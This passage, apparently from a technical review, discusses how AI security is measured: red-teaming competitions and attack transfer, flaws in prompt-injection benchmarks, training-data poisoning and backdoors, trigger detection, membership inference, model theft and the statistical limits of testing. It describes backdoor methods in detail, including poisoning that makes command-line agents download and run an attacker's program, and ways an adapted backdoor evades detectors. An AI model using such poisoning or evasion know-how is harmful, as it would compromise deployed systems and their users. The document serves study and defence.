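Both competitions also tested whether attacks that work on one model work on others, which testers call transfer. In the second, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in the first competition.

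Because of this asymmetry, a tester with little time can start with attacks that beat a resistant model, while testing a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones will make it look safer than it is. Switching to another supplier may also not stop an attacker, since one template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Reflection AI lists further rounds of the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Reflection AI's own model is taking part in a new three-week contest against agents as companies deploy them. NIST's centre helped analyse the late-2025 round and will use the data to improve its own tests, as it explains in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

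### What researchers seldom test

Most of these tests involve one agent, one task and one short run. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026) examines how typical that is. It reviews 22 experimental studies of attacks on agents and 11 benchmarks, ten of which come from those studies.

| What the studies tested | Number |
|---|---|
| A single agent | 16 of 22 studies |
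| Several agents together | 6 of 22 studies |
| A defence | 7 of 22 studies |
| A single agent, among benchmarks | 10 of 11 benchmarks |

Attacks on an agent's memory are fairly well represented in benchmarks, but researchers seldom test whether the damage survives into a later session. For example, a hostile email on Monday might lead the assistant to save a false note about where contracts should go. If the user asks it to send a contract on Thursday, it may follow the note. A test that ends on Monday finds no leak. AgentLAB, one of the benchmarks in the review, does separate the two stages and has 644 cases with attacks that unfold over long tasks.

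Results for one group of agents may not apply to another. In one study, an attacker altered the messages between agents, and agents that worked in a chain were especially vulnerable. In another, one agent tried to extract personal data from the others, and chains were among the arrangements that leaked least. Baek and colleagues see no contradiction, because the studies gave the attacker different powers and measured different damage. But a company cannot conclude from either result that chains are safe or unsafe in general.

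Researchers tested a defence in two of the six studies with several agents and in five of the 16 with a single agent, about a third in each case. These counts do not measure how hard the researchers tried to get round the defences.

The benchmarks use "attack success rate" for different events. Baek and colleagues propose separating three levels of success. At the first, the planted text changes the model's answer. At the second, it changes the agent's plan or choice of action, and at the third, it causes a verified change outside the model, such as a contract being sent outside the company. For the same agent, a benchmark that counts first-level successes will report more of them than one that requires the third level.

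The review included only studies that had published at least some code, data or attack texts, so it cannot establish how common such publication is. It also does not show that the results can be reproduced, because some releases contain a complete test environment but others only selected attacks, and many tests depend on commercial models and online services that change.

Tests are harder to repeat on agents because the same model can act differently on the same request if its memory or a tool's response differs. To repeat a run of the email assistant, another laboratory would need the model version and settings, the instructions, the tools and their permissions, the contents of the mailbox and memory at the start, and the full log.

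### Faults in the benchmarks

Some scores are wrong because of how the benchmark works. In several AgentDojo cases, the planted text replaced information that the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent could not complete the task whether or not it obeyed the attacker. Some checks were also too rigid. One required a person's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right message and then a second one failed.

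*Indirect Prompt Injections* corrected both faults, and GPT-4o's task success under attack rose from 61 to 72 percent. Without the correction, readers would have blamed the attacks for failures the benchmark had caused. NIST's testers fixed further bugs in AgentDojo and published their version, so anyone quoting an AgentDojo score has to state which version was used.

Two other benchmarks have more serious faults. Agent Security Bench, whose inflated attack success rate came up in the discussion of judges, also measures task success badly. It checks only whether the agent called the expected tools, and one Llama model got a perfect score by calling every tool available. InjecAgent does not measure task success, so it cannot detect an agent that does nothing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* recommends against using either benchmark in future security evaluations.

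A check can also report an attack when none took place. *CT0* (2026) reran attacks from the Gray Swan competition and, as a control, replaced the planted instructions with neutral text. In a scenario about approving a fake delivery, the checker still reported a match for both models tested. The agents were apparently approving the delivery anyway, so a match did not prove that the planted instructions had caused the approval. Such controls require one extra run per case.

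Even the names of the tools affect benchmark results. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) changed names and descriptions while keeping the task, the harmful action and the scoring the same. Some harmful tools in Agent Security Bench have names such as "DNSPoisoning". Neutral names raised the attack success rate by 11.7 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 13.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5, presumably because the models had recognised the harmful tools by their original names.

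However, the warning does not fully explain the effect. In MCPTox, a benchmark in which the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, threatening names lowered the attack success rate for GPT-5-mini by 11 percentage points, but harmless names of the same length and form also lowered it by 8.5 points. In AgentDojo, threatening names barely changed the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini, but the model's completion rate on ordinary tasks that needed the renamed tool fell by 5.4 percentage points.

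These shifts are large enough to reverse the ranking of two similar products, so Karamchandani and colleagues recommend running a test under several sets of names. Broader audits, such as *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) and *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), have found scoring faults in many agent benchmarks outside security. One of these benchmarks is τ-bench, where an agent could gain credit by listing every possible answer.

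## How are poisoning, data leakage and model theft measured?

The attacks described so far reached the email assistant through its inbox. An attacker can also corrupt the data a model learns from, get the model to reveal that data, or steal the model itself. An attack success rate measures only part of the damage, because some of it happens before the system is running and some leaves no visible trace in the system's behaviour.

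### Poisoned training data

Attackers often poison training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. To measure the danger, researchers choose a trigger, mix corrupted items into the training data, train a model on it and compare that model with one trained on clean data.

| Indicator | What the tester measures |
|---|---|
| Amount of poison | Number of corrupted items, and their share of the training data |
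| Trigger success | Share of inputs with the trigger that set off the hidden behaviour |
| Clean accuracy | Share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally |
| Near-trigger accuracy | The same for inputs with a similar but wrong trigger |
| Loss of ability | Difference from an unpoisoned model on ordinary benchmarks |

An attacker wants all three middle rates to be high, since a backdoor that goes off at random soon attracts attention.

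Researchers used to measure poison mainly as a share of the training data. This made large models look safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the researchers tested whether the trigger made the trained model produce gibberish too. They measured the rise in perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is, and a rise above 50 meant visibly worse text.

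With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, so the same number sufficed even though its share of the text varied more than twentyfold. Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned (further trained) the finished model Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate.

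The figure of 250 was measured for one simple behaviour, in models much smaller than today's best. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They found that more training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which switched the model from English to German. Three versions of this backdoor started with success rates near 100 percent but faded at different speeds, so a success rate measured once does not show how durable a backdoor is.

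Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether hidden behaviour survives later training. They poisoned 0.1 percent of a text collection of 100 billion tokens (word pieces), trained models on it, and then used only clean data to train the models as command-line agents. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's address. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. The table gives the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 tries triggered the behaviour after all the clean training.

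| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The amount of poison was the same in every row, so the amount alone does not determine the danger. How the poison was written also mattered. These rates come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. When the documents instead showed sample conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger, the file path worked on only 3.2 percent of prompts in the largest model.

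Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, using the rare string and the largest model. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the trigger worked on 1.4 percent of prompts. The exact rate is unreliable, because it comes from a single training run and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower (0.8 percent). Still, the result shows that 250 documents is not a general threshold. An attacker who wants a complicated behaviour may need far more, unless a trigger that rarely works is enough.

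Measured trigger success also depends on the stage of training at which the model is tested. It was low straight after the first round of training, because the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, and rose once clean training had taught them that format. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning at any stage. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on tests of general ability, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean one. The company with the email assistant therefore cannot treat good benchmark scores as evidence that its model has not been poisoned.

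### Data that is harmless until somebody mixes it

A company that buys training examples might first test them by training a small model on them and looking for odd behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how that test can fail.

Researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, so a person or filter would find nothing wrong with them. A second copy of the same model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary number lists, which the original model had written for other users. With these included in its training, the copy answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training for equally long on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

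The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples always contain both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). With nothing to separate the two, the model connects German mainly with the task, which does not occur in ordinary conversation. Clean lists without the name show that the task is not the cause, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. The share L of the hidden trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger is

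L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists connecting the trait with the task and with the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3 percent. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to 76 percent, while adding any number of unrelated examples (q = 0) leaves L at 3 percent.

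The formula's 76 percent is close to the measured 72 percent, but this doesn't validate the formula, because its constants could be chosen freely. The formula also fails for large amounts of poison. Gemma 3 4B, a different model, learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. But the formula correctly predicts that the effect peaks at an intermediate share of poison. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the German rate was zero with no poison, 58.7 percent with 30 percent of the lists poisoned, and zero with all of them poisoned.

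The effect also appears outside number lists. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, labelling those with a white patch as sevens. The network then misread 9.8 percent of other digits as sevens when they carried the patch, and 60.5 percent once the researchers had added clean digits to the training data. The effect was weaker for harmful behaviour in a language model. The researchers trained the model on examples of cheating on tasks, under an instruction that invited cheating. It gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time when trained on these examples alone, and 15.7 percent when they were mixed with other examples. All the language models were small, and the researchers built the poison themselves, so nobody knows how often this happens by accident or in the largest models.

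A supplier's dataset therefore has no fixed level of danger. To test it, the company would have to train one model on the complete mixture it intends to use and another without the supplier's part, then compare the two. This is expensive, and it works only if a test prompt happens to mention Michael.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Researchers who plant a backdoor know the trigger, but a company that downloads a finished model does not, and it may not know what the hidden behaviour would look like either. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. Trying them all at a million a second would take about four years, and the trigger may be longer, or a topic instead of a phrase.

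Generating text from a model without a prompt seldom reveals a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor for people obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt had anything to do with the backdoor.

Reconstructing a trigger from a known behaviour is easier, but it may turn up the wrong trigger. In a 2023 competition, participants received suspicious models and the harmful texts they could produce, and had to reconstruct the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the author's best entry found inputs that produced the harmful text 98.7 percent of the time, but scored only 0.167 for matching the real triggers, compared with 0.14 for random sentences. An input that makes a model misbehave is weak evidence that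 somebody planted a backdoor, because a determined search may get the same text out of a clean model. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier methods for reconstructing triggers and notes that none had been shown to find the true ones, and that most needed models already known to be clean or poisoned.

### How challenges score detectors

The largest programme for testing detectors was TrojAI, which the US intelligence agencies' research body IARPA ran from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its method. For each round, the organisers trained many models, some clean and some with a planted backdoor. They published one set for developers to practise on and kept a second hidden on NIST's computers. Detectors estimated the probability that each hidden model was poisoned. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could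 tune a detector to the hidden set by watching their scores. The organisers exposed such tuning with a third set, which they used less often.

The first scoring rule, cross-entropy, penalised confident mistakes heavily. Giving a clean model a 99 percent chance of being poisoned, rather than 90 percent, doubled the penalty, though both scores wrongly classify the model as poisoned. Teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities, so the programme switched to AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

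Results depended on the kind of model. One method applied a classifier to simple statistics of a model's parameters. Its AUC was 0.99 in three rounds, which covered malware detection and game-playing agents, but only 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 in another malware round.

Detection results also depended on how well the planted backdoors worked. In a 2024 round with language models, the organisers included a poisoned model only if all its triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. Four teams reached a perfect AUC. When the evaluators ran those teams' detectors on models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and in the worst case was roughly chance. Only 12 models met the criteria for that test, and in an earlier round on question answering the median loss was below 0.05. But an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work 95 percent of the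 time, so a challenge with only reliable backdoors may leave out the ones hardest to find.

TrojAI also scored attempts to remove a backdoor, with an indicator called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of trigger success removed) × (share of normal ability kept)

If a repair cuts trigger success from 100 to 20 percent and general ability from 60 to 54 points, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In a snapshot of the language-model round from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52. The score doesn't show which of the two rates was low, although a company would judge a model that lost its backdoor and much of its ability differently from a capable one whose backdoor still works half the time. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved.

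### What recent detectors achieve

Some detectors examine a model before anyone uses it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits two weaknesses of backdoors. First, poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the right prompt can make them repeat parts of those examples, including the trigger. Second, part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner need not find the exact phrase. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones.

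The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 21 percent. Even at 5 percent, scanning 10,000 clean models from a public library would produce about 500 false alarms, probably many more than the number of poisoned models in the library. Microsoft says the scanner needs access to the model's files and has more trouble with backdoors whose output varies, such as those that produce insecure code.

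Another approach looks for backdoors without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses a statistic to rank every token in the vocabulary by its traces in the model's parameters. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. When the attacker adapted by changing which parts of the model the training altered, the method failed in 16 of 16 cases, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Testing detectors on a fixed list of backdoors therefore overstates their performance, just as testing defences on a fixed list of attacks does.

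Other detectors monitor a running model to catch inputs that contain a trigger. *LoRAScan* (2026) reports a method for models customised with small add-on parameter sets. It rejected 98.5 percent of 12,475 inputs with a trigger and accepted 96.6 percent of an equal number of clean inputs. If one request in 10,000 contained a trigger, the method would reject about 340 harmless requests for every attack it stopped. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several such detectors. On a simple, well-learned trigger, all had an AUC of about 0.94 or higher. On a complex trigger that depended on context, two detectors that look for unusual internal states did barely better than chance, while the paper's own method was nearly perfect.

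For a company choosing a model, one that passes a scan is less likely to contain the kinds of backdoor the scanner has been tested on, but it still might. Even the scanner that raised no false alarms missed 5 of 41 poisoned models. A clean scan is weak evidence against a backdoor designed to avoid detection.

### Was this record in the training data?

If the company fine-tunes its assistant on 10,000 old emails, someone who uses the assistant might find out whether a particular email was among them. This attack is called membership inference. It matters most when membership itself is sensitive, as with a model trained on the records of patients with one disease.

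The simplest membership inference attack uses the loss, a number that is low when a model predicts a text well. As *Win-k* (2025) explains, models usually have lower loss on texts they trained on, so the attacker guesses that a text was in the training data if its loss is below a threshold. This method can wrongly flag texts that are easy for every model to predict. A stock phrase such as "please find attached" has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

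In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which corrects for this. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the record in their training data and some without, and measures each model's loss on that record. The attacker then checks which group's losses the target model's loss resembles more. Carlini and colleagues also argued that average accuracy, which researchers were reporting, was the wrong indicator.

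To see why, take the 10,000 emails in the training data and 10,000 similar ones that were not, and imagine two attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Slightly better than a coin toss on every email | Certain about 200 members, tosses a coin for the rest |
| Correct verdicts | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Members found at 0.1% false positives | About 0.1% | About 2.1% |

Accuracy makes both attacks look almost useless and hides a large difference between them. With a limit of ten false alarms among the 10,000 outside emails, attack A correctly identifies about ten members, so half of the emails it flags are false alarms. Attack B correctly identifies about 210, so 95 percent of the emails it flags are members. This is a complete privacy failure for the people who wrote those 200 emails. Researchers therefore now report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such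 as 0.1 percent.

AUC has the same flaw as accuracy, since it averages over false-positive rates that no attacker would accept. An AUC of 0.7 could come from an attack that identifies 40 percent of members with no false positives and classifies the rest at random, or from one that identifies no member with confidence.

Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, which required training reference models on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack worked, whereas earlier attacks that needed less computation had worked only erratically, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. This is good evidence that most records in a large training set are hard to identify, though a few may still be easy.

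Fine-tuning uses fewer records, and models often see each one several times. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares older attacks that need no set of reference models. At a false-positive rate of 10 percent, most of them found 14 to 18 percent of members, while guessing would find 10 percent. A control that used only the words in a text found 9.7 percent. The control matters because members and non-members can differ in ways unrelated to training. For example, if the company's training emails were all from 2024 and the others from 2026, an attack could score well using only the dates.

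### From an attack to a privacy bound

Membership inference also gives a way to check differential privacy, a mathematical promise about a training method. The promise is that adding or removing one record barely changes what the method is likely to produce. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

P(outcome in S, trained on D) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome in S, trained on D′) + δ

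A small ε means strong privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Training methods that give this guarantee usually limit each record's influence and add random noise.

Now let S be all the outcomes in which a membership test says "member". If D contains the record, the probability on the left is the test's true-positive rate. On the right, where the record is missing, it is the false-positive rate. So every possible test must obey

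TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

An auditor can turn this round. Whatever rates an attack achieves, ε must be at least

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose an attack finds 10 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. With δ = 0, ε is at least ln(0.10 / 0.001) = ln 100, or about 4.6. An ε of 2 would limit any attack to 0.74 percent of members at that false-positive rate, so if the developer promised ε = 2, either the proof or the software must contain a mistake.

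The privacy guarantee is meaningful only if the allowance δ is tiny. With δ = 0.1, the same attack would be compatible with ε = 0, because the method could publish one record in ten and still meet the guarantee.

Sampling error weakens the bound. If the auditor used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the two rates correspond to 100 hits and one false alarm. The 95 percent confidence intervals include a true-positive rate as low as 8.2 percent and a false-positive rate as high as 0.56 percent, so the audit supports only ε ≥ 2.7. An auditor needs tens of thousands of non-members to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent well.

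An audit can only raise the lower bound on ε. The older attacks on fine-tuned models, with a true positive rate of 17.5 percent at a false positive rate of 10 percent, imply ε ≥ 0.56. This low value is not evidence of good privacy, because a stronger attack on the same model might raise the bound to 5. The upper bound has to come from a mathematical analysis of the training method, and a model trained without differential privacy has no upper bound.

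### Text that a model repeats

An attacker may want the training record itself, not just proof that the model saw it. To measure this risk, a tester gives the model the start of a training text, for example the first 50 tokens, and checks whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. The extraction rate is the share of texts for which it does. Because this test assumes the attacker already knows how the text begins, testers also count how many training texts the model reproduces without being given the beginning.

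The extraction rate, like the attack success rate, depends on the number of tries, so the tester has to report that number. If the model's parameters are available, the tester can calculate the probability of the exact text without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

Exact matching counts some harmless outputs as leaks and misses some real leaks. A model can complete a famous speech or a standard licence because it has seen hundreds of copies, which reveals no secret, and it can continue "1, 2, 3" without having memorised anything. A contract reproduced with one comma changed does not count as a match. Testers can reduce false alarms by running the same test on similar texts that were not in the training data, and can reduce missed leaks by accepting a few differences.

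Planted secrets avoid the problem of text the model might have guessed. Before training, the tester inserts a random string, called a canary, such as an invented six-digit door code. After training, he ranks all million possible codes by how likely the model finds them. Carlini and colleagues proposed a score for this in 2019, called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the real one)

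If the real code comes first, exposure is about 20 bits, the maximum. If it comes halfway down the list, exposure is 1 bit, about what chance would give. Before its own fine-tuning, the company could easily insert a few dozen such codes into the old emails. The result applies to random codes that appear as often as the canaries, and a real password that staff emailed to each other fifty times is probably at greater risk.

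A low membership inference rate does not guarantee a low extraction rate, or the reverse, so a privacy test should measure both. Hayes and colleagues found that the relation between membership inference and related privacy measures is less simple than earlier work had suggested.

### Copying a model through its answers

When a competitor has trained a copy of a service's model on the service's answers, the main indicator is agreement, the share of new inputs on which the copy and the original give the same output. Agreement differs from the copy's accuracy because a perfect copy also makes the original's mistakes.

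Agreement between a suspected copy and the original model has to be compared with a baseline. Two spam filters that are each right on 95 percent of the same emails must agree on at least 90 percent of them, even if they were developed independently, so 92 percent agreement may not indicate theft. To set the baseline, the tester should train another model on the same emails as the suspected copy, but without the original's answers, and count only the suspected copy's agreement above that model's. Agreement on emails that the original got wrong is especially informative.

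Two chatbot answers can differ in wording and still show the same skill, so exact agreement is a poor measure of how well a copy matches the original. A tester can instead score the untrained copy, the trained copy and the original on the same tasks, then calculate how much of the gap training closed. If the untrained copy solves 40 percent of tasks, the original 80 and the trained copy 70, training closed three quarters of the gap. Other good training data might have produced some of the same gain.

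The other half of the measurement is how many questions the attacker must ask and how much money the attack costs. As with jailbreaks, a curve showing the agreement reached at each level of effort is more useful than a single number. A defence that raises the price of 90 percent agreement from $500 to $50,000 may stop a small competitor even if it does nothing against a large one. The price should include the computing needed to train the copy, and it should be compared with what an honest developer would pay for a model of the same quality.

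### Stolen model files

A thief who gets hold of the weights, the file of learned parameters, has a perfect copy, so agreement is always 100 percent. What matters is how hard the file is to steal. The best-known scale comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It has five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker that the safeguards should withstand:

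| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, explains how the scale arose. The report it summarizes, which Irregular's head co-wrote, lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which class of attacker could carry out each. The report also recommends safeguards for each level of the scale.

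A level is therefore an expert judgement about a set of safeguards. It does not include a count of attempted or successful thefts, so two data centres can have the same level even if thieves have robbed one and never targeted the other. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for the top level, defines that level in terms of judgement, as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

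It is hard to measure directly how well a developer can prevent model theft, because testers cannot reproduce an attack by a hostile state's best intelligence agency, too few thefts are known for statistics, and the most skilful thieves may leave no sign. Grading the safeguards instead helps developers decide what to build and regulators decide what to inspect. But the grades are reliable only if the experts judged the attackers correctly and thought of every route of attack, and if the safeguards work as well in practice as they do on paper.

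Testers can measure parts of the system, for example by calculating how long a thief would need to move the model file out. A one-terabyte model takes 28 hours to transfer at 10 megabytes a second, and 116 days if the owner limits outgoing traffic to 100 kilobytes a second. The owner can then hire a team to try to get around the limit, and record how soon anyone notices.

Even this measure fails when the secret is small, because a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass on some of the methods and know-how behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to this kind of knowledge and lists 44 ways of stealing it. RAND calls the framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

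### Denial of service

Availability is the easiest of the three properties to measure, because engineers already monitor it. The tester runs ordinary requests with and without an attack, compares success rates and waiting times, and measures how long the service takes to recover. Another useful indicator for language models is amplification, the amount of work a hostile request causes compared with a normal one. If a planted puzzle makes the email assistant write 30,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 300, the amplification is a hundredfold, and a few such emails an hour could slow the service for everyone or use up the company's budget. The test should also count requests rejected by the provider's own limits, since an attack succeeds if those limits lock out ordinary users.

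## Can testing ever show that a system is secure?

One confirmed leak proves that the email assistant fails the company's requirement, but two hundred failed attacks do not prove that it passes, because the next one might work. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued half a century ago that testing an ordinary program can reveal faults but cannot show that none are left.

An attack that fails once against a language model may succeed when repeated. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 74 percent at least once when it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness.

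If each request is answered 10,000 times, a judge that wrongly flags 0.01 percent of harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of the requests, even if every answer were harmless. But the judge in this study flagged only 17.9 percent of the requests for another model, Olmo 3 7B, so false alarms probably explain only part of the 74 percent. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave a success rate of 100 percent when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50 percent when a language model judged the answers.

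### What zero successes prove

The 95 percent upper limit of about 3/n, applied earlier to FAR.AI's random attacks, is the success rate p at which n independent attempts would all fail only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Attempts, none successful | Upper limit on the success rate | Successes this allows in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 13,900 |
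| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Some testers calculate the upper limit with 97.5 percent confidence instead of 95. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) does this for 20 runs without a violation, which raises the limit from 13.9 to 16.8 percent. The limit also rises when the judge misses successful attacks, from 3/n to 4/n if it catches only three quarters of them.

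### Attackers choose their messages, and they can wait

The limit holds only for attempts drawn the same way as the tester's. If 500 of 100,000 possible messages work, a random message succeeds 0.5 percent of the time, and 300 random attempts have a 22 percent chance of missing all 500. But an attacker who finds one of the 500 can resend it and succeed nearly every time. More random attempts would measure the 0.5 percent rate more precisely, but would not show how long a skilled person needs to find a working message.

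Having skilled people attack the system is a better test, but the 3/n formula does not apply to the result because it assumes independent attempts. Experts build each attempt on the last, so if 300 of their attempts fail, 3/300 is not a valid upper limit on the attack success rate.

An attacker can also wait until the test is over. Singh analyses one who leaves a system alone while the tester is watching and strikes once it has its certificate. During the test, nothing distinguishes this system from one that nobody is attacking, so the two are equally likely to pass. Suppose the certificate permits H further runs without inspection, the attack raises the failure rate from p to v, and an unattacked system passes the test with a probability of at least 1 − γ. On average, the attacker can then cause at least

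H · (v − p) · (1 − γ)

extra failures. For 1,000 runs, a rise from 0 to 50 percent and a 95 percent chance of passing, that is 475. A stricter statistical test does not lower this number if unattacked systems still pass as often. The result assumes that the attacker can tell when the test has ended, still has access afterwards, and faces nobody who checks the later runs. The company cannot stop strangers from sending email, but it can keep checking.

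### Estimating failures too rare to see

Simply repeating a test is an impractical way to measure very rare failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that measuring a probability of one in a billion to within about 10 percent would take about 100 billion runs. Several methods therefore use smaller samples to estimate how likely rare failures are.

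*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that each request in a small set will produce a harmful answer. It then uses the ten highest values to forecast the highest value, Q, in a much larger set of n requests. The forecast assumes that −ln(−ln Q) increases linearly with ln n.

Suppose the most effective of 100 test messages works once in 10⁴ tries, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10³. The exponent has fallen from 4 to 3. Under the forecasting rule, each further tenfold increase in messages multiplies the exponent by the same ratio, 0.75, giving 2.25 for 10,000 messages and 1.69 for 100,000. The most effective of 100,000 messages would then work about 2 percent of the time.

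Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses the same instructions worded differently. The method also assumes that requests in real use come from the same source as those in the test, which is not true of jailbreaks invented after the test.

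Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts per goal. From the rate after n attempts, they estimate the rate after N:

ASR(N) = 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

The exponent α describes how the difficulty of the goals varies. When many goals are very hard, α is small and the rate climbs slowly. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per goal, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that a goal is impossible if all 100 attempts fail, was off by 12.04 points.

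Feng and colleagues' forecast was too low in nine of 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers a possible reason. In experiments with five small models, α drifted as the number of attempts grew. Biroli's model of the process predicts that α rises. If it does, a forecast with a fixed α underestimates what a persistent attacker can achieve.

Such forecasts depend heavily on the assumed distribution of difficulty. The formula fits the rates for Claude Opus 4.5 after ten and a hundred attempts with an α of about 0.25, and it predicts a rate of 79 percent after a thousand attempts. The two-group model, in which 37 percent of the goals are impossible, fits the same rates but predicts 63 percent.

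Importance sampling makes the rare failure common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal signals to create an unsafe version, collect answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by

(probability in the real model) / (probability in the unsafe version)

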